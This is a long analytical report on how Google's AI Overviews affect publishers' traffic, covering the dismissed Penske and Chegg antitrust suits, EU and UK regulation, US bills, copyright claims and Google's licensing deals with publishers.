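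The gains were more than twice as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those built around facts. A summary is enough for someone looking up the capital of France, but someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion. Most of this advantage disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions.

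This is weaker evidence about traffic than the Wikipedia study because Zhang and colleagues counted comments, not visits. Explicit and ordinary communities may also have grown at different rates for reasons unrelated to Google. Reddit is unusual, too, because AI Overviews cite it very often and Google pays to license its content, so the result for a typical magazine would probably differ.

### What publishers report

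Publishers' own figures show declines but seldom isolate the cause. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by the trade association Digital Content Next, in which the median member's visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down 10% from a year earlier. The calculation above would predict about the same decline if AI Overviews appeared on a quarter of the relevant searches. But changes in the news, Google's rankings and readers' habits also affect a year-on-year comparison, and the association's members have an interest in the result.

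Some sites have fared much worse. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell 90%. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff.

AI Overviews are unlikely to explain all of these losses. Two of the three years in Business Insider's comparison had passed before Google launched the feature in the United States. The Planet D lost 90% of its traffic, but the experiment's average effect would have cut its Google visits by a little under half, even if every search that led to the blog had shown an AI Overview at the top of the page. A blog whose readers mainly want quick facts could lose more than average, but a fall that large suggests that Google was also ranking its pages lower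 or that readers had gone elsewhere.

Some of the lost visitors may have gone to chatbots, as with Chegg's students. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Padilla and others in which people who adopted AI chatbots made about 20% fewer traditional searches, and the drop in browsing was concentrated on smaller websites. This would appear in a publisher's traffic log as a fall in visits from Google even if Google had never built AI Overviews.

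### Google's claims about clicks

Google's main reply is that publishers are using the wrong figures. In an August 2025 blog post, Google's Liz Reid wrote that total clicks from ordinary results to websites had stayed relatively stable over the previous year. She also wrote that the average quality of those clicks had risen, meaning that fewer people quickly went back to the results. She acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic and others gaining it, and said that people increasingly wanted forums, videos and first-hand accounts.

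The post did not include the data behind these claims. Google has records of searches, AI Overviews and clicks that no outside researcher can match, and could release totals without identifying any user. In 2025 its reports to website owners also combined clicks from AI Overviews with other search clicks, so a publisher could not separate them. Danny Goodwin of Search Engine Land also complained about the missing data when Penske sued. Until Google publishes some of this data, its claim about total clicks deserves less weight than studies whose methods others can examine.

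The claim could still be true, because more searches can make up for fewer clicks per search. If AI Overviews appeared on 18% of searches, as in Pew's study, and removed 38% of the clicks from those searches, Google would need about 7% more searches to keep total clicks steady. If they appeared on 42% of searches, as found in early 2026, it would need about 19% more.

Google has said that AI Overviews make people search more. In May 2025 it reported over 10% more searches in its largest markets for the kinds of queries that show them. But 10% more searches at 0.38 clicks each would still leave clicks on those queries about 31% lower than without AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often people searched, though search habits might take longer than two weeks to change. If searches grew for other reasons, total clicks could hold steady even if AI Overviews left publishers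 with fewer clicks than they would otherwise have had.

The experiment tested the quality claim more directly. If AI Overviews mainly removed pointless visits, the remaining clicks should have been better on average. But the groups did not differ meaningfully in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed on the page. The researchers did not measure whether visitors bought anything or subscribed, so Google could still be right about some valuable kinds of visit, but it has not shown this.

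The same study offers some evidence against Google's argument that AI Overviews improve search. People who lost them without knowing it were just as satisfied with Google at the end of the study and found information just as easily, though a general survey question may not detect a few seconds saved on each search. People sent to AI Mode who stayed in the study made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. So many people dropped out of the AI Mode group that this comparison is only suggestive.

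In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that sending people to the human-created web would be "a core design principle" of AI Mode, as quoted by Search Engine Journal. That was a statement of intent, and early evidence suggests that AI Mode is not fulfilling it.

### Which sites lose most

Websites that answer short factual questions seem to lose the most traffic. PPC Land reports that 71% of searches in the experiment sought information, and the measurable loss of clicks occurred in these searches. The researchers found no clear effect when people were trying to reach a particular website or buy something, although they had fewer such searches to study. The results from Wikipedia and Reddit fit this pattern.

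A publisher may lose heavily on some pages and little on others. *Billboard*'s page on who topped the chart last week is as easy for an AI Overview to replace as one of Chegg's homework solutions. Someone who types "Rolling Stone" into Google, however, will probably still visit *Rolling Stone*. Sites that used to rank first for common questions also have more to lose than sites that rarely got those clicks.

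A site's size may also affect how much traffic it loses. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI search linked to the thousand most visited websites more often than traditional search did, and to smaller sites less often. That would make it harder for a small publisher to win back readers through citations. But they compared links rather than visits, and say more research on cause is needed. On Reddit, small and medium-sized communities had the largest relative gains, so being small is not always a disadvantage.

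Keeping content away from AI companies may not protect a publisher's traffic either. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers had about 7% less total traffic within six weeks. Few visitors came from chatbots at the time, so the loss of chatbot links probably doesn't explain the drop. Blocking may instead have reduced direct visits from people who had seen a newspaper's name in an AI answer. The study did not test opting out of AI Overviews, which could have a quite different effect.

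## Whether the remedy lies with courts, Congress or regulators

Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that antitrust law cannot stand in for lawmakers' power to deal with economic harm that innovation may cause, Abu-Fadel reported. He thought any general answer would have to come from lawmakers, though he did not recommend a new law. A British regulator had already ordered Google in June 2026 to let publishers keep their content out of AI answers, and the regulator did not have to prove an agreement or any wrongdoing to do so.

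### What Mehta said at the August hearing

After Mehta dismissed *Helena*, Chegg and Penske asked for oral argument, saying their cases differed from that one "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex. He denied the request in May but left open the possibility of granting it later, and the two sides argued before him on 25 August.

Most of what is publicly known about the hearing comes from Kint, who attended it. Search Engine Journal's article relied on his posts, so it is not independent confirmation. Kint plainly wanted Penske to win, and that may have affected which remarks he quoted.

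By his account, Google's lawyers called the old exchange of content for traffic a "vague historical course of dealing" and repeatedly described AI Overviews as a "product improvement". Mehta replied that Google had made the improvement "on the backs of the publishers". He added that such improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny", a phrase from one of the cases in Penske's brief. He said he had "sympathy" for publishers over their lack of control, called the situation "really unfair", and asked why Google should not face antitrust scrutiny for it.

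Search Engine Journal took these remarks as a sign that Penske's case might survive, but Mehta dismissed it five weeks later. The remarks are compatible with the ruling, because judges often use a hearing to test the side they are inclined to agree with, and a plaintiff cannot sue over unfairness under the Sherman Act. Penske's lawyer told Mehta that publishers "by and large can't say no to this". That describes pressure well, but Mehta's main difficulty was that he could not find an agreement.

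Mehta also suggested that Google's search engine was in some respects like an "essential facility", but said the question was beyond his pay grade. Under the essential facilities doctrine, a monopolist that controls something its competitors need and cannot reasonably build for themselves must share it on fair terms. The idea goes back to a 1912 case about a group of railways that owned the bridges and terminals at St Louis. But the Supreme Court said in *Trinko* it had never recognised the doctrine, so a trial judge has little room to rely on it. Penske had also told Mehta that it was not asking Google to share any facility.

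### Why existing antitrust law might be enough

Congress wrote the Sherman Act in general terms and left courts to apply it to practices nobody had thought of in 1890. Courts have since used it against oil companies, telephone companies and software makers without waiting for a new statute each time. On this view, AI Overviews need no special law, because plaintiffs have long accused monopolists of using power in one market to get something valuable in another.

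The Act also protects sellers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), California beet growers said the sugar refiners they supplied had agreed on what to pay them. The Supreme Court let the growers sue and said the Act's protection is not limited to consumers. Unlike Google, the refiners had conspired with one another, but the case shows that underpaying suppliers can itself be the harm.

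In a 2018 article on mergers, the law professor Scott Hemphill and the economist Nancy Rose argued that courts should block a merger that gives a buyer more leverage over its suppliers, even if consumers pay no more. If the same reasoning applies to a monopolist's conduct, publishers would not have to show that Google's users are worse off. That would help publishers, because most users seem to like AI Overviews or hardly notice them.

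American law normally lets a monopolist charge high prices, and by the same logic a dominant buyer can usually pay low ones. Publishers have a fairly good argument that Google's case is different because it kept its power illegally. A low price that results from paying Apple to keep competitors out is different from one that results from lawful success. But it is hard to show how much those payments lowered the price.

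Supporters of court action also worry about delay. If free content gives Google an advantage over its AI competitors, as Kint and Penske argued, a law that takes several years to pass might come after the market has settled.

Mehta had an earlier chance to help publishers without any new law. One proposal at the remedies trial in the government's case would in effect have separated Google's search crawler from its AI products, letting publishers opt out of AI uses while staying in search results, according to Digiday. Another would have banned exclusive content deals between Google and publishers. His September 2025 ruling described publishers' dilemma but did not order the opt-out. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body with more than 2,000 member publishers, complained that the ruling "did not address the ability of Google to further cement its market power" through AI.

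Publishers therefore lack control over AI uses partly because of the law and partly because of how Mehta used his powers. Still, a remedy has to be related to the violation, which was paying for default placement.

### Why it might be the wrong tool

The best precedent against the publishers on price is probably *Kartell v. Blue Shield* (1984). A dominant health insurer in Massachusetts paid doctors only if they agreed not to charge its patients extra. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, held this was lawful. He saw the insurer as a buyer bargaining for a low price, and did not think judges should decide whether the price was reasonable. Penske could reply that Blue Shield was bargaining only over the services it was buying, whereas Google used its position in search to get content for something else.

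A second objection is that payment for content is a question for copyright law, which already decides what creators can charge for. Copyright protects wording but not facts, however much work went into finding them, as the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about telephone listings. If an AI Overview takes only the chart positions from a *Billboard* article, copyright gives *Billboard* no right to charge for them. An antitrust order making Google pay would come close to creating a property right in facts, enforceable only against Google.

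This is a serious point, but it leaves out the value of access. *Billboard* doesn't own the chart positions, but it can refuse a crawler access to its server, and some AI companies may pay for reliable access to fresh articles whatever copyright law requires. Penske complained that it could not refuse Google in the same way.

Antitrust law would also bind only companies with market power. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, raised a similar concern about the British rules, according to *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA. The group warned that Google would need publishers' consent for grounding, while other AI developers would only have to obey ordinary copyright law. Google said that parts of the proposal could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". But competition law often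 places extra restrictions on dominant companies, and there is a practical reason to do so here, because publishers can block OpenAI's crawlers without disappearing from search.

The hardest problem for a court would be setting a price. A jury could use other companies' licences to estimate past losses, but a judge setting future terms would have to decide what an AI model's use of a year of *Variety* is worth, and revise that figure as the models changed. A federal court in New York has done similar work since 1950, settling disputes over what the songwriters' group ASCAP may charge for its music. But that system grew out of a settlement with the government, and it covers one industry with many years of comparable deals.

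A court is much better placed to order Google to stop making one use of content a condition of another than to set a price for that content, though either order would require supervision. A legislature or regulator is better suited to decide whether publishers should be paid, how much, and whether the same rule should apply to every AI company.

### What Congress has before it

Several bills in the current Congress deal with consent, payment or disclosure when AI companies use other people's work, but none is specifically about search.

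| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPIED Act | April 2025 | Require consent, and compliance with any payment terms, before AI uses works that carry digital labels of their origin | Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | July 2025 | Let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work for AI without prior consent | Senate Judiciary Committee |
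| TRAIN Act | July 2025 | Let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether an AI model was trained on their work | Senate and House Judiciary Committees |
| CLEAR Act | February 2026 | Make AI companies notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data | Senate Judiciary Committee |

None of the four bills appears to have become law. Any that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

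The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts would help publishers prove how their work had been used, but would not entitle them to payment. Both concern training, whereas an AI Overview can draw on an article that was not in the model's training data. The COPIED Act also covers the use of protected works to generate new material, which might include grounding, but a publisher would have to label its pages first.

A right to refuse may be worth little to a publisher that depends on Google. If the law required Google to get *Variety*'s consent, Google could make consent a condition of appearing in search, and *Variety* would probably agree. The AI Accountability Act, sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to dealing with this. Under the bill, consent would not count if a company made it a condition of a service that did not reasonably need the material. Lawyers would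 then argue about whether a search engine reasonably needs to use articles in AI answers, which is much the same argument Penske and Google had over whether AI Overviews are part of search.

In 2019 France became the first country to adopt a new European right for news publishers to charge platforms for showing extracts of their work. The legislature left the bargaining to publishers and platforms, and the right led to payments only after the French competition authority enforced it. At first, Google said it would show extracts only from publishers who let it do so for free, and most of them agreed. The authority ordered Google in April 2020 to negotiate in good faith, fined it €500 million in 2021 for failing to do so properly, and fined it another €250 million in 2024, partly for using publishers' content to train its chatbot without telling them.

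The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, an earlier American bill, tried to address bargaining power directly. It would have let news publishers negotiate jointly with the largest platforms without breaking antitrust law, and sent some payment disputes to arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither reached a full Senate vote, and the second lapsed in January 2025. Joint negotiation would have addressed Penske's race-to-the-bottom argument better than an individual opt-out does, because publishers could have refused Google together. The bill would probably not have helped Chegg, which does not publish news.

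### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission, which enforces competition law for the European Union, opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' content for AI. It is investigating under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. Article 102 applies to what a company does alone, so the Commission does not have to find an agreement between Google and publishers.

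Article 102 also differs from Section 2 of the Sherman Act by listing unfair purchase prices and unfair trading conditions as examples of abuse, a difference that matters more for payment. Liability under American law mostly depends on whether a monopolist has shut out competitors, whereas a dominant company can also break European law by exploiting the businesses that deal with it. Penske's complaint that Google paid nothing for its articles would fit this rule fairly well. The Commission would still have to show that zero was an unfair price, and would face the same questions about what publishers already gain from search.

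DW reports that the Commission is looking at whether Google pays publishers too little for the content in its AI summaries, or sets unfair conditions for keeping it out. The Commission is also examining YouTube. According to its announcement, copied on the Dutch site 1848, people who upload videos must let Google use their data to train AI models without payment, while YouTube's policies bar other AI developers from training on the videos. The YouTube concern resembles Penske's argument that free content gives Google an advantage over its AI competitors.

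Google said the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", as quoted by Fortune (2025). If the European Commission finds an abuse, it can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue and order changes to its conduct or structure, according to PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices*.

The case, numbered AT.40983, was still open in late May 2026, when the British regulator checked the Commission's page on it. EUbusiness notes that opening an investigation does not prejudge the result. The Commission has called the case a priority but has no legal deadline for finishing it. Its earlier case over Google's treatment of competing shopping sites took almost seven years from the opening of proceedings to a fine in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine seven years later.

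While the Commission investigates, national competition authorities in the EU cannot apply the same EU rules to the same conduct, and national courts must avoid decisions that would conflict with the one it is considering, as European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use* explains. A publisher in France or Germany may therefore find it harder to get a quick decision in its own country.

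### The British rules

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has already made binding rules for Google. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it set rules in advance for a company with "strategic market status", which means substantial and entrenched market power and a strategically important position in a digital activity. The CMA stresses that this status does not mean the company has broken the law.

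The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025, proposed rules on publishers' content on 28 January 2026, and imposed them on 3 June. The whole process took nearly 17 months, starting with the designation investigation in January 2025. Penske's suit was shorter, but it ended before anyone had examined the evidence.

The CMA relied partly on a power to stop a company from requiring or encouraging others to use one of its products alongside another. It used that power to stop Google from making publishers take part in its AI services in order to appear in ordinary search. Penske and Chegg wanted Mehta to condemn similar conduct. The CMA had to show that its rule was proportionate and served one of the aims in the 2024 Act, such as fair dealing. It did not have to find a promise of traffic, define a market in referrals or decide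 who had standing to sue.

Google must let publishers control the use of their content for AI training and grounding, both in search and outside it. It may not lower a site's ranking in ordinary results for using these controls. It must also credit publishers clearly in AI answers and explain how it uses their content. Google will give publishers figures on how often their pages appear in AI answers and how many clicks result, though it can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. This data would have been useful to Penske and Chegg, which had to rely largely on outside estimates.

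The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for answers that Google shows to users in the UK. The rules give *Variety*, for example, the right to keep an article out of AI Overviews shown in London, but not those shown in Los Angeles. The CMA also forbade Google to retaliate in other countries, for example by ranking a site lower there because it had opted out in the UK.

Google told the CMA, as it had told Judge Mehta, that search was an integrated product rather than a collection of separable features. But it accepted that separate controls were feasible. At first it objected to letting publishers opt out page by page, because it said it would have to keep recrawling pages. The CMA saw no evidence of this, and Google later said it could build such a control in nine months. The CMA never had to rule on whether AI Overviews were a separate product.

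Google had more success on other points. Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could see and block each one. The CMA thought separate crawlers would work about as well as better controls but would be less proportionate. It also declined to require separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly because too many settings might confuse publishers. Google may still use a publisher's text if it appears in an open-source dataset, an exception that many publishers called a loophole.

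The largest omission is payment. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for them to opt out in practice, and asked it to move on to fair payment terms. The CMA expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position, and says it will work on further measures "if needed". It plans to watch whether Google signs more deals with publishers. That seems a sensible test, because the right to opt out will not have changed much if few publishers use it and few get paid.

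### What Google's newer opt-outs do

Google announced on 18 March 2026 that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out specifically of AI features in search. The CMA was then considering responses to its proposed rules. Mehta dismissed *Helena* two days after Google's announcement. Google told the CMA it expected to launch parts of the control in June, and by August it was rolling out parts of it, according to the CMA's summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

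| Control | What it keeps content out of | Where it applies | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding outside search | Worldwide | Since September 2023 |
| Opt-out from AI features in search | Grounding of AI Overviews and AI Mode | Required for users in the UK | Required by 3 December 2026 |
| Page-by-page version of that opt-out | The same, for single pages | Required for users in the UK | Required by 3 March 2027 |
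| Training control for search AI | Further training of the models behind AI answers in search | Required in the UK | Required by 3 December 2026 |

Google can meet the last of these requirements partly through Google-Extended, which already works worldwide, as PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* notes. Google told the CMA that it could stop adding withheld content to the models used only for AI answers in search, but could not remove content already in them, so opting out now does not undo past training.

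Search Engine Journal wrote in August that publishers could opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and did not describe the option as limited to Britain. If Google withdraws or narrows the option in the United States, American publishers have no ruling that requires Google to keep it. Mehta's remedies do not require Google to offer an opt-out, and he dismissed the suits that might have led to such a requirement.

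The page-by-page control should make opting out more practical for publishers with mixed content. For example, *Rolling Stone* could hold back an exclusive interview and leave its tour dates available.

Opting out probably has little effect on a publisher's traffic, as Agarwal and Sen's results suggest. The new control is most useful as a bargaining tool for publishers whose material Google cannot easily replace, so it should help *Rolling Stone* more than Chegg.

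## What publishers can still do after the dismissal

Mehta dismissed both cases, reportedly without prejudice, which leaves Penske and Chegg free to sue Google again over the same conduct. Google had asked him to dismiss Penske's case with prejudice, which would have barred the same claims and probably related ones that Penske could have included the first time. Penske might then have been unable to sue over the copyright in the articles behind AI Overviews.

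A dismissal without prejudice can still be final, and so open to appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington distinguishes between dismissing a complaint, which leaves the plaintiff to write a better one, and dismissing the whole case. In *Ciralsky v. CIA* (2004), it held that a plaintiff could appeal once the whole case was over, even though he was also free to start a new one. On appeal, Penske or Chegg would argue that Mehta was wrong about the complaints before him. In a new suit they could add facts, but they would have to persuade a trial judge again.

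### Appealing or suing again

Penske Media and Chegg had 30 days to appeal, until about 30 October 2026. Neither appears to have announced an appeal or a new suit by early December, but the press may have missed a notice of appeal because it is a short filing. If both companies let the deadline pass without getting an extension, a new suit is probably their only way to revive the antitrust claims.

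Penske Media and Chegg still have time to file a new suit. Antitrust damages can reach back four years, so a suit filed by May 2028 could cover losses since AI Overviews launched. But under the rules of the court in Washington, D.C., a second case between the same parties on the same subject normally goes to the judge who dismissed the first. The companies could file elsewhere, though Google would probably ask for a transfer to Washington.

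The most valuable addition to a new complaint would be a message in which Google told a publisher to accept AI uses or leave search. Without one, the companies would need a different theory, such as Singh's argument about Google's power as a buyer of content. They would also have to define their markets more carefully. 久遠 reports that Mehta rejected the attempted monopolisation claims partly because they were vague about the market.

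Chegg has little money for a second attempt. It expects adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of only about $1 million in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

### How much the ruling counts in other courts

Other publishers can still sue. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a different case, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). But Mehta spent years on the government's case and probably knows Google's search business better than any other judge, so Google's lawyers will quote him wherever a publisher sues.

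Publishers might have a better chance in California. Trial judges there must follow *Betaseed*, a sugar-beet seed case in which the appeals court in San Francisco treated coercive reciprocal dealing as closely related to tying. The same court held in *Epic Games v. Apple* that a contract can fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act even if one side wrote it and the other could only accept or refuse. Neither decision solves the publishers' main problem, which is that most websites have no contract with Google that covers crawling, whereas the beet farmers and app developers did have contracts. But a judge applying *Betaseed* might give more weight to the pressure on publishers and less to whether Google had promised them traffic.

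An appeal in Washington would have carried some risk for publishers in general. If the appeals court had agreed with Mehta, his reading of the law would have bound every trial judge in the city and been harder to challenge in other courts.

### Unjust enrichment in a state court

Mehta did not decide the state-law claim that Google had unjustly enriched itself. A federal judge can hear a state-law claim alongside a federal one, but usually leaves it to the state courts if the federal claims fail early. Penske and Chegg could file the claim in a state court. Federal law pauses the filing deadline for such a claim while it is before a federal judge, and gives the plaintiff at least 30 more days afterwards.

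An unjust enrichment claim avoids most of the problems that defeated the antitrust case. A plaintiff generally has to show that it gave the defendant a benefit, that the defendant kept it, and that keeping it without paying is unfair. The plaintiff does not have to define a market or prove a monopoly. It also does not need an agreement, because courts developed unjust enrichment largely for cases where no contract sets out who owes what. Mehta's conclusion that Google and the publishers had no bargain could even help, since courts often reject the claim when a contract already covers the subject.

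The main danger for a state-law claim is preemption, which means that federal copyright law overrides it. Congress did not want states to create their own versions of copyright, so a claim fails if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right much like those in the Copyright Act, such as the right to copy. It can survive if it depends on something substantially different, such as a breach of confidence.

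In December 2025, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, applied this rule to digital publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training models on the publisher's articles. He held that copyright law overrode the claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Penske's claim is similar because it also seeks payment for the use of articles in AI.

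The lyrics website Genius has already sued Google over copied text without claiming copyright infringement, and lost. Genius suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results, so it varied the apostrophes in its lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and then found the same pattern on Google. It did not own the copyright in the songs, so it sued in a New York state court for breach of its terms of use and unjust enrichment. Google moved the case to a federal court, which dismissed it because the claims were in substance copyright claims. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

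Publishers can also lose claims over facts, such as *Billboard*'s chart positions. Copyright does not protect facts, but many courts hold that it overrides state-law claims to them because they appear in the kind of work that copyright covers. One narrow exception, for "hot news", lets a publisher sue a direct competitor that takes time-sensitive information the publisher spent money gathering, if such copying threatens the publisher's incentive to gather it at all. *Variety* might be able to use this exception for a scoop, but Chegg's physics solutions are not time-sensitive.

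Penske's best reply is that its complaint is about coercion as well as copying. Ziff Davis could block OpenAI's crawler without losing its search traffic, whereas Penske could not safely block Google's. The difference is real, but a judge might say that coercion only explains how Google came to copy the articles, and that Penske still wants to be paid for the copying. An unjust enrichment claim looks cheaper to bring than a second antitrust case, but not much more likely to succeed.

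### Copyright suits over AI answers

Publishers have mostly brought copyright claims over AI answers against companies smaller than Google. News Corp's Dow Jones and *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024. Pachal, who writes about AI and the media, noted in 2025 that News Corp's arguments about copied articles and competing summaries could apply just as easily to Google. He thought publishers had held back because they feared losing their remaining search traffic.

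Google faces a copyright suit over AI training. Eumi Lee, a federal judge in California, let some infringement claims proceed in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She dismissed claims about ten models other than Gemini because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models. Even a win for the plaintiffs on training would not settle whether Google can use a newly published article as a source for an AI answer.

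A copyright plaintiff doesn't need to show that Google has a monopoly or agreed to anything, but it does have to prove things that Penske did not:

- It owns the copyright in particular articles and has registered them. A publisher normally cannot sue over an American work before registration, which is a chore for a site that posts hundreds of stories a week. The Copyright Office has let news websites register their updates in monthly batches since 2024.
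- Google copied protected expression. For training and grounding, the publisher can point to the copy of the whole article that goes into Google's systems. For the answer on the screen, it has to show that the wording or structure is too close to the original, and not merely that both contain the same facts.

Google can then argue fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market.

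Judges differ over when a summary is too close to the original article. In November 2025 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, let a group of publishers including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* pursue a claim that the AI company Cohere produced summaries that copied their articles' expression and could replace them. Earlier that year Stein, in the same court, had rejected a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over bullet-point summaries, which he found too different from its articles. In a copyright case over the answers themselves, Google would quote Penske's concession that the answers are often not "substantially similar" to its articles. That concession matters less to a claim about training or grounding.

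The fair use question is less settled. Abu-Fadel reports that the federal appeals court in Philadelphia recently upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing product. The ruling helps publishers because Google's answers also compete with the pages they draw on. But Ross did not build a general search engine or write new summaries with a language model, and the decision binds only courts in that region.

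Agarwal and Sen's experiment would be useful evidence of harm to publishers' market, but a court would have to separate the clicks lost because an answer copied an article's expression from those lost because it gave a fact anyone may repeat. If most readers wanted only the fact, most of the lost traffic would not count toward that harm.

Google could also argue, as it did successfully against the writer Blake Field, that publishers gave it permission by leaving their pages open. That argument gets stronger as Google adds opt-outs, because a publisher that can now keep its pages out of AI Overviews without leaving search, but doesn't, will find it harder to argue that Google used them without consent.

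Stein's ruling in the Ziff Davis case also limits what a publisher can achieve with robots.txt. Ziff Davis said OpenAI had illegally bypassed its robots.txt instructions, which told OpenAI's crawler to stay away. American law forbids bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works, but Stein held that the instructions were not such a barrier, Bloomberg Law reported. A publisher that wants this protection would need something that blocks crawlers, such as a login.

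### Publishers' other antitrust suits

Publishers' strongest antitrust suits against Google concern advertising. Many publishers use Google's software to sell space on their pages and Google's exchange to find buyers. In 2025, Brinkema ruled against Google over this business and also found that Google had tied the exchange to the software.

Gannett, the *Daily Mail* and a large class of website publishers are suing over the same conduct in New York. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they have asked the judge not to let Google postpone a trial while it appeals against the government's victory. Gannett, now called USA TODAY Co., has a trial date of 5 April 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company puts its damages through 2024 at $901 million. Tripled damages would be about $2.7 billion, roughly three times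 the company's market value.

Mehta's reasoning barely applies to these cases. The publishers have contracts with Google and pay it a share of their advertising revenue, so they can easily show an agreement. They are also customers in the markets where they say Google harmed competition, which makes their right to sue much clearer. Penske's case was weak because of the unusual kind of exchange it alleged, a problem that Google's ordinary customers do not have.

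Yelp's suit over local search results is closer to Penske's because it also involves tying and the design of the results page. Google can cite Mehta's view that AI Overviews and search are one product, but Yelp has better evidence of separate demand than Penske had.

### Google's payments in the United States

Publishers can also sell Google the kind of content that Penske accused it of taking for AI answers. According to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, Google has been testing payments to roughly 100 digital publishers, based on how much their content contributes to its AI answers. The test, called the AI contribution pilot, covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini.

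Most of Google's payments to publishers seem to be tiny. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) cites The Information's report that participants receive about 0.1% of their advertising revenue. One publisher earned more than $1 million over a year and another received about $50,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026). At 0.1%, the first publisher would need over $1 billion a year in advertising revenue, which very few publishers have, so the rate must vary a great deal. Participants also say that Search Console, Google's reporting tool for website owners, makes it hard to track their contribution from month to month, according to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

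A site that gets half its visits from Google might lose about 8% of its total visits to AI Overviews. If its advertising revenue fell by the same proportion, a payment equal to 0.1% of its original advertising revenue would replace about one-eightieth of the loss.

The pilot could still help publishers in court. Google has found some way to measure how much a publisher's content contributes to its answers, which makes it harder to argue that the contribution can't be priced. But a jury might treat Google's low payments as the going rate.

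### The deals in Britain

*The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Google is offering most major news publishers in Britain confidential AI deals. The two-year deals give Google access to articles for training, grounding and AI Mode. They reportedly include non-disclosure terms and clauses that stop the publisher from suing. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* have signed, and each earns a few million a year. One large publisher that planned to sign said it could leave with 90 days' notice.

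The *Financial Times* announced its deal in February 2026. According to Press Gazette (2026), FT chief executive Jon Slade called the deal a licence for "a series of AI pilot projects" and said he did not yet know where it would lead.

Google and some on the publishers' side give different accounts of what it is paying for. Google says it pays for extra display rights and for ways of delivering content. Digiday similarly reports that Google is willing to pay for controlled access to material such as archives, but not for training. Kint thinks Google bundles the rights into larger deals to avoid putting a price on content licences. A person with close knowledge of Google told Ponsford that the company was "renting peace", meaning it was paying publishers not to sue and would stop once the threat had passed.

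Publishers have trouble refusing partly because many already depend on Google's money. Since 2020 Google has paid them to appear in News Showcase, a section of Google News, and national publishers in Britain received £1 million or more a year. Kint said that Google was offering the AI deals to all its British Showcase partners, and that a publisher that refused might lose its Showcase income and have to lay off journalists. Google says that it is still renewing Showcase agreements, and that more than 200 publications worldwide have joined its separate News AI programme, which it announced in December 2025 with partners including *The Washington Post*. Gehan's *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing* described Google's approach to that programme as tightening the screws on publishers.

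An adviser to large publishers called the offers a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by giving in, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither gave in. Suppose two newspapers are each deciding whether to sign. The table gives invented figures for what the first would earn a year from Google's payments and the traffic that comes with them.

| | The second newspaper refuses | The second newspaper signs |
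|---|---|---|
| **The first newspaper refuses** | £5 million | £1 million |
| **The first newspaper signs** | £6 million | £2 million |

The first newspaper earns £1 million more by signing, whether or not the second signs. The second faces the same choice, so both sign and get £2 million each, though they would have got £5 million each if both had refused. Penske's race-to-the-bottom argument about opt-outs has the same structure.

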